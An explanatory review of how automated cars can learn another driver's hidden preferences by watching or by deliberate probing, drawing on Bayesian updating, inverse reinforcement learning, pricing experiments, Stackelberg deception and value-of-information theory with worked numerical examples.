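# Learning another agent's preferences by active probing or passive observation, and how to alternate between them

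## Two ways to learn what another driver wants

People and machines often have to act around someone whose preferences they do not know. They can learn those preferences by watching what the person does anyway, or by doing something that prompts a response. Watching takes little effort, but it may never reveal the preference that matters. Prompting a response usually reveals more, but it takes time, reduces safety or loses goodwill. Much of the research concerns automated cars, which have to predict within seconds what a stranger will do, with little to go on except movement.

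An automated car in the right-hand lane of a motorway needs to move left. Another driver is slightly behind it in the left lane, and the gap in front of that driver is just big enough if the driver slows down. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) starts from much the same situation, in which some drivers will never brake to let a car in, others gladly make room, and this driver's type is unknown. The car can stay in its lane and observe the other driver's speed, or it can move a little towards the line and observe how the driver responds.

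Drivers often refuse to yield. In *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) filmed a busy merging section in Nanjing by drone on working-day mornings over a year. In 21.7% of voluntary lane changes and 28.6% of those required by the road layout, at least one driver in the target lane closed the gap instead of yielding. Among drivers who had to get round a crash on the same stretch of road, 79.4% met such a refusal. Crashes are unlikely to attract pushier drivers, but congestion changes how people behave, so a refusal is evidence about the situation as well as the person.

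Knowing what an individual driver is like still helps a planner. *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants* (Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer, 2017) found that, in simulated freeway lane changes, a planner given every driver's internal state performed significantly better than one that treated all drivers as identical.

### Hidden traits and beliefs

A *utility function* is a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them. For a driver, it might add points for speed and subtract them for closeness to other cars. Researchers usually assume they know the general form of the function, or of the behaviour that follows from it, except for one unknown quantity, the *hidden trait*. Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, used the driver's desired speed as the hidden trait in one simulation and the desired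 gap to the car ahead in another. Sadigh and colleagues used attentiveness, giving their distracted driver a utility function with less weight on avoiding collisions. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving*, used a trait with two values, cautious and aggressive, which determines whether a driver opens or closes a gap for a merging car. These models treat the trait as fixed during an encounter, but Sadigh and colleagues point out that it might change, since a defensive driver could turn aggressive when probed.

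The car's *belief* is a probability distribution over the possible values of the hidden trait. *Passive observation* means updating the belief from whatever the other driver does, without choosing actions for what they will reveal. *Active probing* means choosing actions at least partly because the other driver's response will reveal the trait. The two differ in the reason for an action, which nobody can tell from the action alone. Other drivers may respond even to a car that keeps its lane. *Pride and Prejudice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which models lane changes as two-way communication, similarly observes that a human driver's speed and position reveal preferences whether or not the driver means them to.

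Probing is a form of *exploration*, which means acting to learn. *Exploitation* means acting on what one already believes, such as pulling into a gap because the other driver will probably yield.

Passive observation can lead to errors that more observation does not correct. Wang, Lyu and Dolan describe an automated car in front of a person who would like to go faster. The automated car is in the way, so the person matches its speed. If the automated car learns only by watching, it concludes that the person prefers that speed, even though its own position is holding the person back.

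### From a response to a belief

*Bayes' rule* turns a response into a new belief. Write $\theta$ for the hidden trait, $b(\theta)$ for the belief, $c$ for the car's action and $a$ for the other driver's response. Then

$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta) = \frac{P(a \mid c, \theta)\, b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(a \mid c, \theta')\, b(\theta')}$$

Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of each trait value by the chance that a driver with that trait would respond this way, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. A response that every type of driver is equally likely to give leaves the belief unchanged. In Zhu and colleagues' model, this happens whenever the automated car is not both ahead of the other driver and within range. Both types then cruise at their desired speed, so watching them for longer does not help tell them apart.

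The rule needs the likelihood $P(a \mid c, \theta)$, and the usual source is the *Boltzmann model*, the assumption that a person is exponentially more likely to take actions with higher utility:

$$P(a \mid c, \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta U_\theta(a, c)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta U_\theta(a', c)}}$$

Here $U_\theta$ is the utility function of a driver with trait $\theta$, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the driver picks the better action. When $\beta$ is zero, the driver chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, the driver's choices become perfectly rational. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes this model as the most popular stochastic model in research on inferring what people want, and *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) traces it to Luce (1959).

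There is a principled argument for the model. Suppose a person settles for "good enough", so the expected utility of their choice falls short of the best by some tolerable amount. Many probability distributions over choices fit that description. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) shows that the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy among them, so it adds no further assumptions about the person. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that random noise does not account for all the ways in which people fail to act optimally. For example, a driver looking at a phone misses the nudge altogether rather than picking slightly worse actions at random. If the car's model contains only courteous and pushy drivers, a Bayesian update will treat the lack of response as evidence of pushiness.

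### A courteous or a pushy driver

Suppose that the driver in the left lane is either courteous or pushy, and that the car initially assigns each possibility a probability of 0.5. If the car keeps its lane, a courteous driver holds speed with probability 0.9 and a pushy one with probability 0.85. If the car nudges towards the gap, a courteous driver slows with probability 0.8 and a pushy one with probability 0.2. These numbers are illustrative.

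| Car's action | Response | If courteous | If pushy | Overall chance | Belief in "courteous" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps lane | Holds speed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.875 | 0.514 |
| Keeps lane | Changes speed | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.400 |
| Nudges | Slows | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| Nudges | Does not slow | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.200 |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. For example, when the driver slows after a nudge, the new belief is 0.8 × 0.5 divided by (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), which is 0.8.

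The Boltzmann model relates these probabilities to the drivers' preferences. With only two possible responses, the logarithm of the odds between them equals $\beta$ times their difference in utility. After a nudge, the two types have opposite preferences, with a scaled utility difference in favor of slowing of 1.39 for the courteous driver and −1.39 for the pushy one. While the car stays in its lane, both prefer to hold speed by similar amounts, 2.20 for the courteous driver and 1.73 for the pushy one.

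*Entropy* measures how spread out a belief is:

$$H(b) = -\sum_\theta b(\theta) \log_2 b(\theta)$$

An even split between two types has an entropy of one bit, and certainty has an entropy of zero. *Information gain* is the fall in entropy after an observation. Before acting, the car can compute only the expected gain, which is the average over the possible responses, weighted by their probabilities. Whether the other driver yields or refuses after a nudge, 0.722 bits of entropy remain, so the expected gain is about 0.28 bits. After watching, the expected entropy is 0.875 × 0.9994 + 0.125 × 0.9710, or about 0.996 bits. The expected gain is therefore about 0.004 bits, less than a sixtieth of the gain from a nudge.

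Watching passively for longer is a slow way to learn what a driver wants. Even if every observation of the driver holding speed were independent evidence, it would take 25 in a row for the belief to reach 0.8, the level it reaches after a single yield to the nudge. The observations are also not all independent, because a driver who held speed a second ago will mostly be holding it now for the same reasons.

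The nudge's advantage depends on how noisy people are. Doubling $\beta$ makes the two types slow with probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06 and raises the nudge's gain to 0.68 bits. Halving it makes the probabilities 0.67 and 0.33 and lowers the gain to 0.08 bits. If a designer sets $\beta$ too high, the car will change its belief too much in response to weak evidence.

Zhu and colleagues simulated nearly this encounter on an on-ramp. The automated car's belief about the other driver stayed neutral until, 0.8 seconds in, the automated car accelerated to draw a reaction. The other car yielded, the belief moved to "cautious", and by 5.2 seconds the automated car was merging ahead without braking. In a three-lane highway scene, the automated car probed in a similar way by edging towards the next lane. This time the other car sped up to close the gap, and the automated car kept its lane until the other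 had passed. The simulated drivers followed the same two-type model that the planner used, so these runs show that the mechanism works when the model is right, but not how well it would work with people.

### Planning a probe

To choose a nudge, a car has to plan for what happens after it. The planners of Sadigh, Wang, Zhu and their colleagues all use *model predictive control*. The planner computes a short sequence of actions, the car carries out the first, and the planner starts again from the new situation. For the on-ramp, Zhu and colleagues had it plan 15 steps ahead, each a tenth of a second long. The planner needs a model of how the cars move and how each type of driver would respond, and it scores each candidate sequence on such things as speed, lane position and clearance from other cars. To plan a probe, it must also predict how the car's belief about the other driver will change.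 Sadigh and colleagues added expected information gain to the score. Zhu and colleagues' planner instead compares possible futures, each with the belief the car would hold by then, and chooses a probe when the later benefit outweighs what it loses at first. Control engineers use the term dual control for this double effect of an action, on the road and on later knowledge. Constant replanning lets a car drop a nudge as soon as the gap closes, but it takes a lot of computing. In the highway scene, even with a neural network settling about three quarters of the discrete choices in advance, most solves took between 0.3 and 0.65 seconds, longer than the 0.2-second step they were planning for.

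### Asking instead of nudging

Asking a question is also an action chosen for the response it will bring, and the same mathematics applies. A person comparing two options is more likely to choose the one with higher utility, so we can use Bayes' rule to update our estimate of their preferences from their answer. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which studies people's comparisons of AI outputs, proposes lowering the rationality parameter $\beta$ where cognitive biases are likely to distort a person's judgement.

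Drivers have few ways to ask each other what they want. In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) discusses vehicles that can ask their own driver to clarify a request, and cautions that how far earlier findings about drivers still apply depends on how the vehicle elicits its observations. But a vehicle can't question a stranger in the next lane. A turn signal comes closest, though it announces an intention without obliging anyone to answer. Wang, Lyu and Dolan doubt that signals or radio links between cars would be enough, partly because the links need infrastructure and partly because many drivers don't think of changing lanes until another vehicle blocks them. In the simulated traffic jam of *Would you trust a vehicle merging into your lane?* (2023), the merging car signalled, then negotiated through its movements, and dropped in behind if the participant left no room.

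Asking a driver what they would do also gives different evidence from seeing how they react. A driver may sincerely say that they let people in, yet close the gap when late for work. A physical probe tests the behaviour itself, but only in the current situation.

### What a probe costs, and when to pay it

One drawback of probing is delay. In the on-ramp episode, the automated car gave up its target speed for a while to learn what the other driver wanted. The delay can be longer when the other driver refuses to give way. In Zhu and colleagues' simulated roundabout, an automated car that met an aggressive driver put off its exit and drove another lap.

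Probing is also risky because a nudge works by creating a small conflict that the other driver has to resolve. Sadigh and colleagues kept collision avoidance in the planner's score while the car was probing, but still named safe exploration as a problem for future work. The risk is greatest with a distracted driver, whom the car most needs to identify and who is least likely to react in time.

Probing can also annoy or alarm the other driver. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, had 20 people merge in a driving simulator, sometimes with each other and sometimes with an automated car, without telling them which. They looked at the automated car for longer and felt safe less often after interacting with it, and some called it aggressive. Its controller was adapted from one that Sadigh and colleagues had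 designed to anticipate people's reactions. It had no stated reward for gathering information, so the result is evidence about assertive automated driving in general and only indirectly about probing.

Holding back also has drawbacks. In WUKY's radio interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the reporter Katherine Bindley recalled that Waymo's driverless taxis used to let everyone else go first at a four-way stop. The company then made them "confidently assertive", reasoning that cars that are too passive can disrupt traffic. Bindley also described cars that changed lanes without signalling, and one that made an illegal U-turn in front of the police.

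Probing and watching both have drawbacks, so the 0.28 bits alone don't determine what the car should do. If an equally good gap is about to open behind the other driver, the car gains nothing from learning whether that driver is courteous, however much information it gets. We therefore need evidence of when probing leads to a better drive overall than watching does.

A method that uses both watching and probing also has to divide time between them. In the worked example, the first nudge brings an expected 0.28 bits of information, and a second nudge, after the driver has yielded once, brings an expected 0.18, so probing becomes less useful as it succeeds. Wang, Lyu and Dolan had their car alternate between five seconds of watching and five of probing. *When to Probe and When to Act* (Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, 2026) instead uses a penalty for uncertainty that shrinks as the planner becomes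 more certain of what the driver wants, with no set time to stop probing.

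## Theory: what watching and probing can reveal

How much time a learner should spend probing depends partly on what it could learn by watching forever, which is sometimes very little. People with different preferences can behave identically, and a learner that acts on its current belief can settle into actions that produce no new evidence. Probing can overcome both problems if people with different preferences respond differently to the probe and answer honestly.

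### Different preferences, same behaviour

Researchers call the task of inferring a utility function from behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which utility functions fit a given pattern of behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their theorem for an agent that moves between a finite number of states and always acts optimally. Let $R$ list the utility of each state, and let $P_a$ hold the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action $a$. $P_\pi$ holds the same probabilities under the behaviour $\pi$ that the observer sees. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about the next step compared with this one. Then $\pi$ is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$ and in every state,

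$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

The term $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the total discounted utility the agent can expect from each state if it keeps behaving as observed. The inequality therefore requires the observed action to lead, on average, to states at least as good as those any other action would lead to. Many choices of $R$ usually satisfy it, and $R = 0$ always does, because all actions are then equally good. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how Ng and Russell chose among the candidates by requiring the observed behaviour to beat the alternatives by a margin, which is a sensible way to break ties but adds no evidence about the agent.

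Noise in people's choices helps a little. A driver who overtakes nine times in ten probably has a stronger preference for it than one who overtakes six times in ten, whereas two perfect optimisers would both overtake every time. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied a noisy agent of this sort, a Boltzmann agent that looks ahead and weighs each action by its immediate utility plus the discounted value of where it leads. They assumed that the observer knows every choice probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ exactly, along with $\beta$, $\gamma$ and the probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. Even so, the observer can assign any value $v(s)$ to each state, and exactly one utility function will produce both those values and the observed behaviour:

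$$U(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the utility function contains $nk$ numbers. The choice probabilities in each state sum to one, so across all states they provide only $n(k-1)$ independent constraints, which leaves $n$ numbers undetermined.

Suppose, for example, that a driver is stuck behind a lorry on a road that is clear beyond it. At each step the driver either waits or overtakes, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 1$. An indifferent driver, who doesn't care about any of this, overtakes half the time. A reluctant driver finds overtaking unpleasant, at a cost of 9, but gains 1 from every later step on the clear road. Those later gains are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 9. The cost and the benefit cancel, so the reluctant driver also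 overtakes half the time. (The arithmetic assumes that a driver on the clear road still has two equally good things to do, because this model gives a small bonus for having options.)

| | Indifferent driver | Reluctant driver |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Utility of overtaking | 0 | −9 |
| Utility of each step on a clear road | 0 | 1 |
| Chance of overtaking when the road beyond is clear | 0.5 | 0.5 |
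| Chance of overtaking when it leads straight to another lorry | 0.5 | 0.0001 |

An observer could watch these two drivers on the first road for years without telling them apart, because they generate data with the same distribution there. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no estimation method can distinguish agents in that case. On a road where overtaking only puts the driver behind another lorry, the observer could tell them apart almost at once.

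Cao and colleagues proved that two settings are typically enough. Suppose that an observer sees the same utility function at work under transition probabilities $T$ and $\tilde{T}$ and discount factors $\gamma$ and $\tilde{\gamma}$. They call the two settings *value-distinguishing* if the equation

$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, w(s') = \tilde{w}(s) - \tilde{\gamma} \sum_{s'} \tilde{T}(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde{w}(s')$$

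can hold for all states and actions only when at least one of the functions $w$ and $\tilde{w}$ is constant. In that case, either no utility function fits both sets of behaviour, or only one does, up to an added constant that affects no decision. The two lorry roads meet this condition. Cao and colleagues add a practical warning: if the settings are too alike, the equations are badly conditioned, and small errors in the estimated choice probabilities become large errors in the utility function. A very timid probe has the same weakness, since it hardly changes the other driver's situation.

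How much this matters depends on what the learner wants to predict. Someone who needs to know only how often drivers overtake on the first road can use either utility function. A car needs to know more, because it has to predict how a driver will react to a move the car has not yet made. Designers usually narrow the problem by assuming a short list of types, such as cautious and aggressive. Watching can then identify the type as long as the candidates behave differently in the situations that come up. But this relies heavily on the assumed list, and watching may not show that the list is wrong. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which extends the result to much more general sets of states and actions, also notes that behaviour places no limit on the utility of states and actions that never occur.

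### What an experimenter gains

Amin and Singh considered a learner who can choose the environments in which the agent acts. They treated utility functions as equivalent if they differ only by an added constant or a positive multiplier, since neither ever changes what an agent does. The remaining ambiguity comes from observing the agent in too few environments, and experiments can remove it.

In their example, an agent in a grid with walls always takes the shortest path to square $x$. It may want only $x$, or it may also like square $y$ a little, with some of its shortest paths happening to pass through $y$. Moving the walls distinguishes these explanations. In one layout, the agent goes to $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most four, which also shows roughly how much it values $y$ relative to $x$.

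An experimenter with complete control over the environment can learn an agent's whole utility function quickly. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, and keeps the preferred states until only the best remains. The worst state is found in the same way. For every other state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, adjusting the odds until the agent is close to indifferent. For $d$ states and an error of at most $\varepsilon$, on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, the number of experiments grows only as $\log(d/\varepsilon)$. With 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 experiments are needed.

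Nobody has that much control over a person's surroundings, so Amin and Singh also studied an experimenter limited to a fixed set of environments. At each step, the experimenter greedily picks the environment that guarantees the largest cut in the volume of utility functions still consistent with the evidence. If $V$ is an upper bound on the initial volume, then $n \ln(V/\varepsilon)$ greedy experiments remove at least as much volume, to within $\varepsilon$, as the best plan could guarantee with $n$ experiments. Amin and Singh tested this method in simulated 10-by-10 mazes, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Their best estimate from any single maze was still off by more than 5 for the utility of at least one square.

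An automated car can't change the road layout, but it is part of the other driver's environment. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) draws this connection for *Stackelberg games*, in which a leader acts first and a follower gives its best reply. The leader designs the follower's environment by committing to a course of action. Nudging towards the gap is a small experiment of this kind, though the car can run only the few that are safe.

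### When the evidence dries up

Even if the types behave differently in some situations, a learner may never create those situations. Economists studied this problem in pricing, where every price a shop sets is also a test of demand. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, compared the seller to a gambler facing two slot machines with unknown payouts. After a run of bad luck on the better machine, the gambler may sensibly switch to the other one and never get the evidence that would correct the mistake. Rothschild showed that a seller with a finite set of prices can follow the best possible plan and still never learn the true demand.

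In *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) give an example with only two types of demand. A seller offers a product to one customer after another at a price $p$ between 0.5 and 1.5. The chance of a sale is either $1.4 - 0.9p$ or $0.8 - 0.3p$, and the seller doesn't know which. At a price of 1, both formulas give a chance of 0.5, so the seller learns nothing about demand from a sale or refusal at that price. The seller updates its belief by Bayes' rule and always charges the price with the highest expected profit from the next customer. Once it assigns a probability of 0.67 to the second, less price-sensitive demand, that price is 1, and its belief never changes again. The ideal price is 0.78 under the first formula and 1.33 under the second, so the seller loses about 8% or 6% of its expected profit, respectively, on every later customer.

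Sellers who start with a different belief can also get stuck at 0.67. Harrison and colleagues proved that in the linear case the belief can approach 0.67 but never cross it. If the seller starts at 0.5 and demand is in fact the less price-sensitive kind, the belief will certainly end up at 0.67. If demand is the more sensitive kind, their formula gives a probability of one half. If the two kinds are equally likely, as this seller initially believes, the seller fails to learn the truth three times out of four.

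A small amount of probing fixes the problem. One remedy forbids prices close to 1, and another charges an experimental price whenever the belief comes near 0.67. In simulations with 2,000 customers and well-chosen settings, the total loss was about the profit from seven ideal sales opportunities with the first remedy and four with the second. Without a remedy, the loss keeps growing in proportion to the number of customers. Passive learning fails when the action that looks best is also one to which every type responds alike, and the same paper has an example where this doesn't happen and no remedy is needed. With S-shaped demand curves, the most profitable price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the belief changes, skipping the uninformative price of 0.95, so the seller learns the truth very quickly just by pursuing profit.

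Staying in its lane can be such an action for a car. If the car's initial estimate is that the other driver is probably pushy, it will stay in its lane. Courteous and pushy drivers then behave almost identically, as in the earlier worked example. The same difficulty arises with a driver stuck behind an automated car.

A learner that plans ahead can still fall into the trap, because knowing that information will be useful later does not guarantee enough probing to find the truth. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) shows that a firm which looks only at immediate profit will, with probability one, learn the wrong return on its advertising, even though its model of the market includes the truth. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, extend the analysis to a Bayesian decision maker that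 values future information. There can be resting points, where a wrong belief leads to an action whose results agree with that belief. If the decision maker starts out confident enough of a belief near one of these points, it stays wrong with a probability as close to one as we like. This holds for every discount factor below one, so no limited amount of patience guarantees complete learning. Their setting has a straight-line relationship and bell-shaped noise, which is much simpler than traffic.

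### Driving the predictions apart

A probe must be an action to which the types respond differently, and a planner can search for one. Ward, Yu and colleagues (2023) set this up in *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games* as a game in which a leader and a follower each choose a whole path through space. The follower tries to track some transformation of the leader's path without too much effort, and its choices are noisy. The leader has a finite list of hypotheses about the follower's utility function.

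For any path that the leader might take, hypothesis $i$ predicts the follower's position and velocity at time $t$ as a bell-shaped distribution with mean $\xi_t^i$ and covariance $\Lambda_t^i$, which describes the spread. The leader chooses the path that maximises

$$\min_{i<j} \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} (\xi_t^i - \xi_t^j)^\top \left[(\Lambda_t^i)^{-1} + (\Lambda_t^j)^{-1}\right] (\xi_t^i - \xi_t^j),$$

less a penalty for abrupt changes in its controls. The sum measures how far apart two hypotheses' predictions lie over the next $\tau$ steps, relative to the noise. Taking the minimum over pairs makes the leader work on whichever two hypotheses are hardest to tell apart. The leader's path affects only the means, so it can separate the predictions but cannot make the follower less noisy. In the experiments, the leader used model predictive control and updated its belief before each new plan.

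Suppose two hypotheses predict positions on a line that are 2 metres apart, each with a standard deviation of 2 metres. One observation then shifts the log odds by 0.5 on average, which turns even odds into about 1.6 to 1. If the leader can find a path that puts the predictions 6 metres apart, the average shift is 4.5, which turns even odds into about 90 to 1.

Ward and colleagues ran two simulated games, each with three hypotheses and 100 repetitions, and compared their method with a leader following random paths. In the first, the follower chased one of three rovers and the leader had to work out which. The optimised rovers set off in different directions, and the leader's belief ended up orders of magnitude closer to the truth than with random paths. In the second, a driving assistant suggested a path along an L-shaped road to a driver who might go slower than suggested, follow the suggestion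 or go faster. The method had a significant advantage only after the first six seconds, by which time a lane change may be over. The road's edges left the assistant less room to choose an informative path. Random paths are also an easy standard to beat, and a car driving normally might reveal more or less than one moving at random. The comparison shows that designing a probe is better than moving at random, but it did not test whether probing is better than watching. The method also ignored collisions.

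No choice of path can help if the types respond identically to everything the leader can do. Probing can also mislead the leader if the true hypothesis is missing from its list, a case that Ward and colleagues assume away. Suppose the car's list contains only the courteous and pushy types from the worked example, and the driver described earlier misses three nudges while looking at a phone. The car's probability of "pushy" then rises from 0.5 to 0.985, so probing has made it confident in a wrong answer when watching would have left it uncertain. Adding a distracted type to the list helps only if some response distinguishes that type from the others. Whether the driver slows is not enough to do this, but whether the driver speeds up to close the gap might be.

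### When the other party knows it is a test

So far the follower has answered honestly, by choosing what it really prefers at the time. But a follower that knows the learner will use its answer may prefer to give a false one. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* (Loginova and Taylor, 2006) adds this possibility to Rothschild's problem. A seller meets the same buyer twice and can raise the second price if the first purchase suggests that the buyer is keen. Keen buyers therefore sometimes refuse a high first price that they would otherwise have accepted. The seller foresees this and often sets a first price that reveals nothing, although experimenting would sometimes be profitable if it met a different buyer each time. In the equilibrium that is best for the seller, it never sets an informative first price.

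The damage can be much greater. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, studied a leader who learns the follower's preferences from its replies or payoffs and then commits to the strategy that looks best. They proved that a follower can steer the leader to any outcome that gives her at least her *maximin* value, the most she could guarantee herself whatever the follower did. Learning from such a follower therefore guarantees her no more than she could have secured without learning. The follower can efficiently compute the false preferences it needs. In one example, an honest follower gets 0.1 and the leader 0.9. By pretending to be indifferent where it is not, the follower raises its payoff to 1 and reduces the leader's to 0.

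*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) examines how a leader can respond to this deception. In one example, a ranger can patrol one of two areas, and a poacher is equally likely to be type A, who especially prizes the first area, or type B, who values both equally. If poachers behave honestly, the ranger learns their type, patrols accordingly and gets an average payoff of 0.25. But a type A poacher does better by acting like type B, which draws patrols away from the first area and lowers the ranger's average to 0. The ranger can prevent this by very slightly tilting the patrols used against type B, so that a type B poacher attacks the second area. A type A poacher pretending to be type B would then have to attack there too, which is worse for it than behaving honestly. The ranger's average recovers to 0.2475, just below the 0.25 from honest poachers.

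Finding the best such policy, or even approximating it, is computationally intractable when there are many types, but feasible for a small fixed number. Deception can also benefit the leader. Gan and colleagues show that, in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a follower who falsely appears willing to cooperate can persuade the leader to cooperate too, leaving both better off.

In these models, the follower knows a lot, including what the leader wants and how she will use what she learns. A driver who meets an automated car for a few seconds is unlikely to know this much. But drivers who meet the same company's cars every day could discover by trial and error that closing the gap once makes the car give up. A courteous driver in a hurry would then have a reason to act pushy, and the car would wrongly infer that he is pushy, even if its nudge were perfectly designed. The ranger's remedy would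 be harder to apply here, because it deters only people who know the policy in advance.

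## Theory: what a probe is worth and when to make it

A probe can help only if the response might change what the car does next. The *value of information* measures that help. It is the expected improvement in the car's outcome from deciding after an observation rather than before it, leaving out the cost of the observation. Let $d$ be a decision, such as merging ahead, and let $r(d,\theta)$ be its payoff when the other driver has trait $\theta$. If $b$ is the current belief and $b_a$ the belief after response $a$ to the car's action $c$, then

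$$\mathrm{VOI}(c) = \sum_a P(a \mid c)\, \max_d \mathbb{E}_{b_a}[r(d,\theta)] \;-\; \max_d \mathbb{E}_{b}[r(d,\theta)].$$

The sum is what the car can expect if it waits for the response before deciding, and the last term is what it can expect if it decides now. The difference is never negative, because the car can always ignore the response.

In the earlier example, the driver is equally likely to be courteous or pushy. A courteous driver slows for a nudge with probability 0.8 and a pushy one with probability 0.2. Suppose merging ahead is worth 4 if the driver is courteous and −10 if the driver is pushy, while merging behind is worth 1 with either. If the car assigns probability $p$ to "courteous", merging ahead has an expected value of $14p - 10$. This is greater than 1 only when $p$ is above 11/14, or about 0.79, so at $p = 0.5$ the car should merge behind.

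With one nudge, the driver slows half the time, which raises $p$ to 0.8 and makes merging ahead worth 1.2. Otherwise the car merges behind and gets 1. The average is 1.1, so the nudge is worth 0.1. If the car can nudge twice before deciding, and each type of driver responds to the two nudges independently, the driver slows both times with probability 0.34. This raises $p$ to 0.94 and makes merging ahead worth 3.18. In every other case the car merges behind. The average is 1.74, so two nudges are worth 0.74, and the second adds more than six times as much as the first.

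| Nudges before deciding | Expected payoff | Value of information | Added by the last nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.74 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 2.08 | 1.08 | 0.31 |
| Certain knowledge of the type | 2.50 | 1.50 | |

One yield raises the belief to 0.8, barely past the threshold, so merging ahead is only slightly better than the alternative. A second yield raises it well past the threshold. A third nudge then adds little, because even a refusal would only lower the belief back to 0.8, which still slightly favors merging ahead.

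### When a little information is worth nothing

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that information, unlike many goods, may not have diminishing returns. As Chade and Schlee (2000) summarise the argument in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*, the marginal value of a small amount of information is zero under Radner and Stiglitz's assumptions. Free information never does harm, so unless it is useless, its returns must increase over some range.

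*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) gives the intuition that when there are only a few sensible actions, each is best over a whole region of beliefs, so an observation that leaves the belief in the same region does not change which action is best. In the merging example, even 22 independent passive observations of the driver holding speed could not move the belief from 0.5 past 0.79. The belief stays in the same region, so together the observations are worth exactly zero, although each carries some information.

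Radner and Stiglitz cautioned that the result depends on how one measures the amount of information. Whitmeyer uses measures such as the expected fall in entropy, and lets the decision maker pick the most useful experiment for each amount of information. Information then never has increasing returns, and even the smallest amount is worth something. If the decision maker gets the least useful experiment for each amount, small amounts are worthless from nearly every starting belief. A car falls between these cases because it can choose its own movements but not how drivers respond.

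The number of bits a probe is expected to yield is therefore a poor guide to its value. Suppose a courteous driver who sees the car's turn signal flashes the headlights one time in ten to let the car in, and a pushy driver never does. Signalling and waiting for a flash yields an expected 0.05 bits, less than a fifth of the 0.28 bits from a nudge. But its value is 0.15, 50% more than the nudge's, because a flash shows for certain that the driver is courteous.

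Increasing returns also affect where to probe. Frazier and Powell, in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, found that a learner comparing many identical alternatives often does better to ignore some than to measure all equally. Suppose the car could merge ahead of either of two drivers, whose types are independent. One nudge at each is worth 0.15, while two nudges at the same driver are worth 0.74.

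### Dual control

A planner that looks only one step ahead can miss a good probe. Suppose the delay and annoyance of each nudge reduce the payoff by 0.2. A planner that considers a single nudge values it at only 0.1, so it stays in its lane. It does not account for a second nudge, which would be worth 1.28 if the driver yielded to the first. A planner that looks two nudges ahead will nudge once, then nudge again if the driver yields and give up if the driver refuses. It makes 1.5 nudges on average, which reduces the payoff by 0.3, so its expected payoff is 1.44, compared with 1 for staying in its lane. The first nudge provides more bits of information than the second, so a planner that considered only information would rank them in the wrong order.

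Control engineers have studied this problem since 1960, when the Soviet theorist Alexander Feldbaum began publishing on what he called *dual control*. As Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, explain, an ordinary adaptive controller uses only past observations, while a dual controller also takes account of observations it has yet to make. It does this by treating its own belief as part of the state. If $x$ describes the positions and speeds of the cars, the best achievable payoff from step $k$ onwards satisfies the *Bellman recursion*

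$$V_k(x,b) = \max_c \Big\{ r(x,c) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{k+1}(x',b')\big] \Big\},$$

where $x'$ is the next state of the road and $b'$ the belief after a Bayesian update on the driver's response. The expectation runs over the driver's possible traits and responses. Because $V_{k+1}$ depends on $b'$, an action with a lower immediate payoff can still be best if it leads to a more useful belief. The recursion needs no separate reward for information, and it recommends a probe only when the later benefit exceeds the cost. The two-nudge plan above comes from working this recursion backwards by hand.

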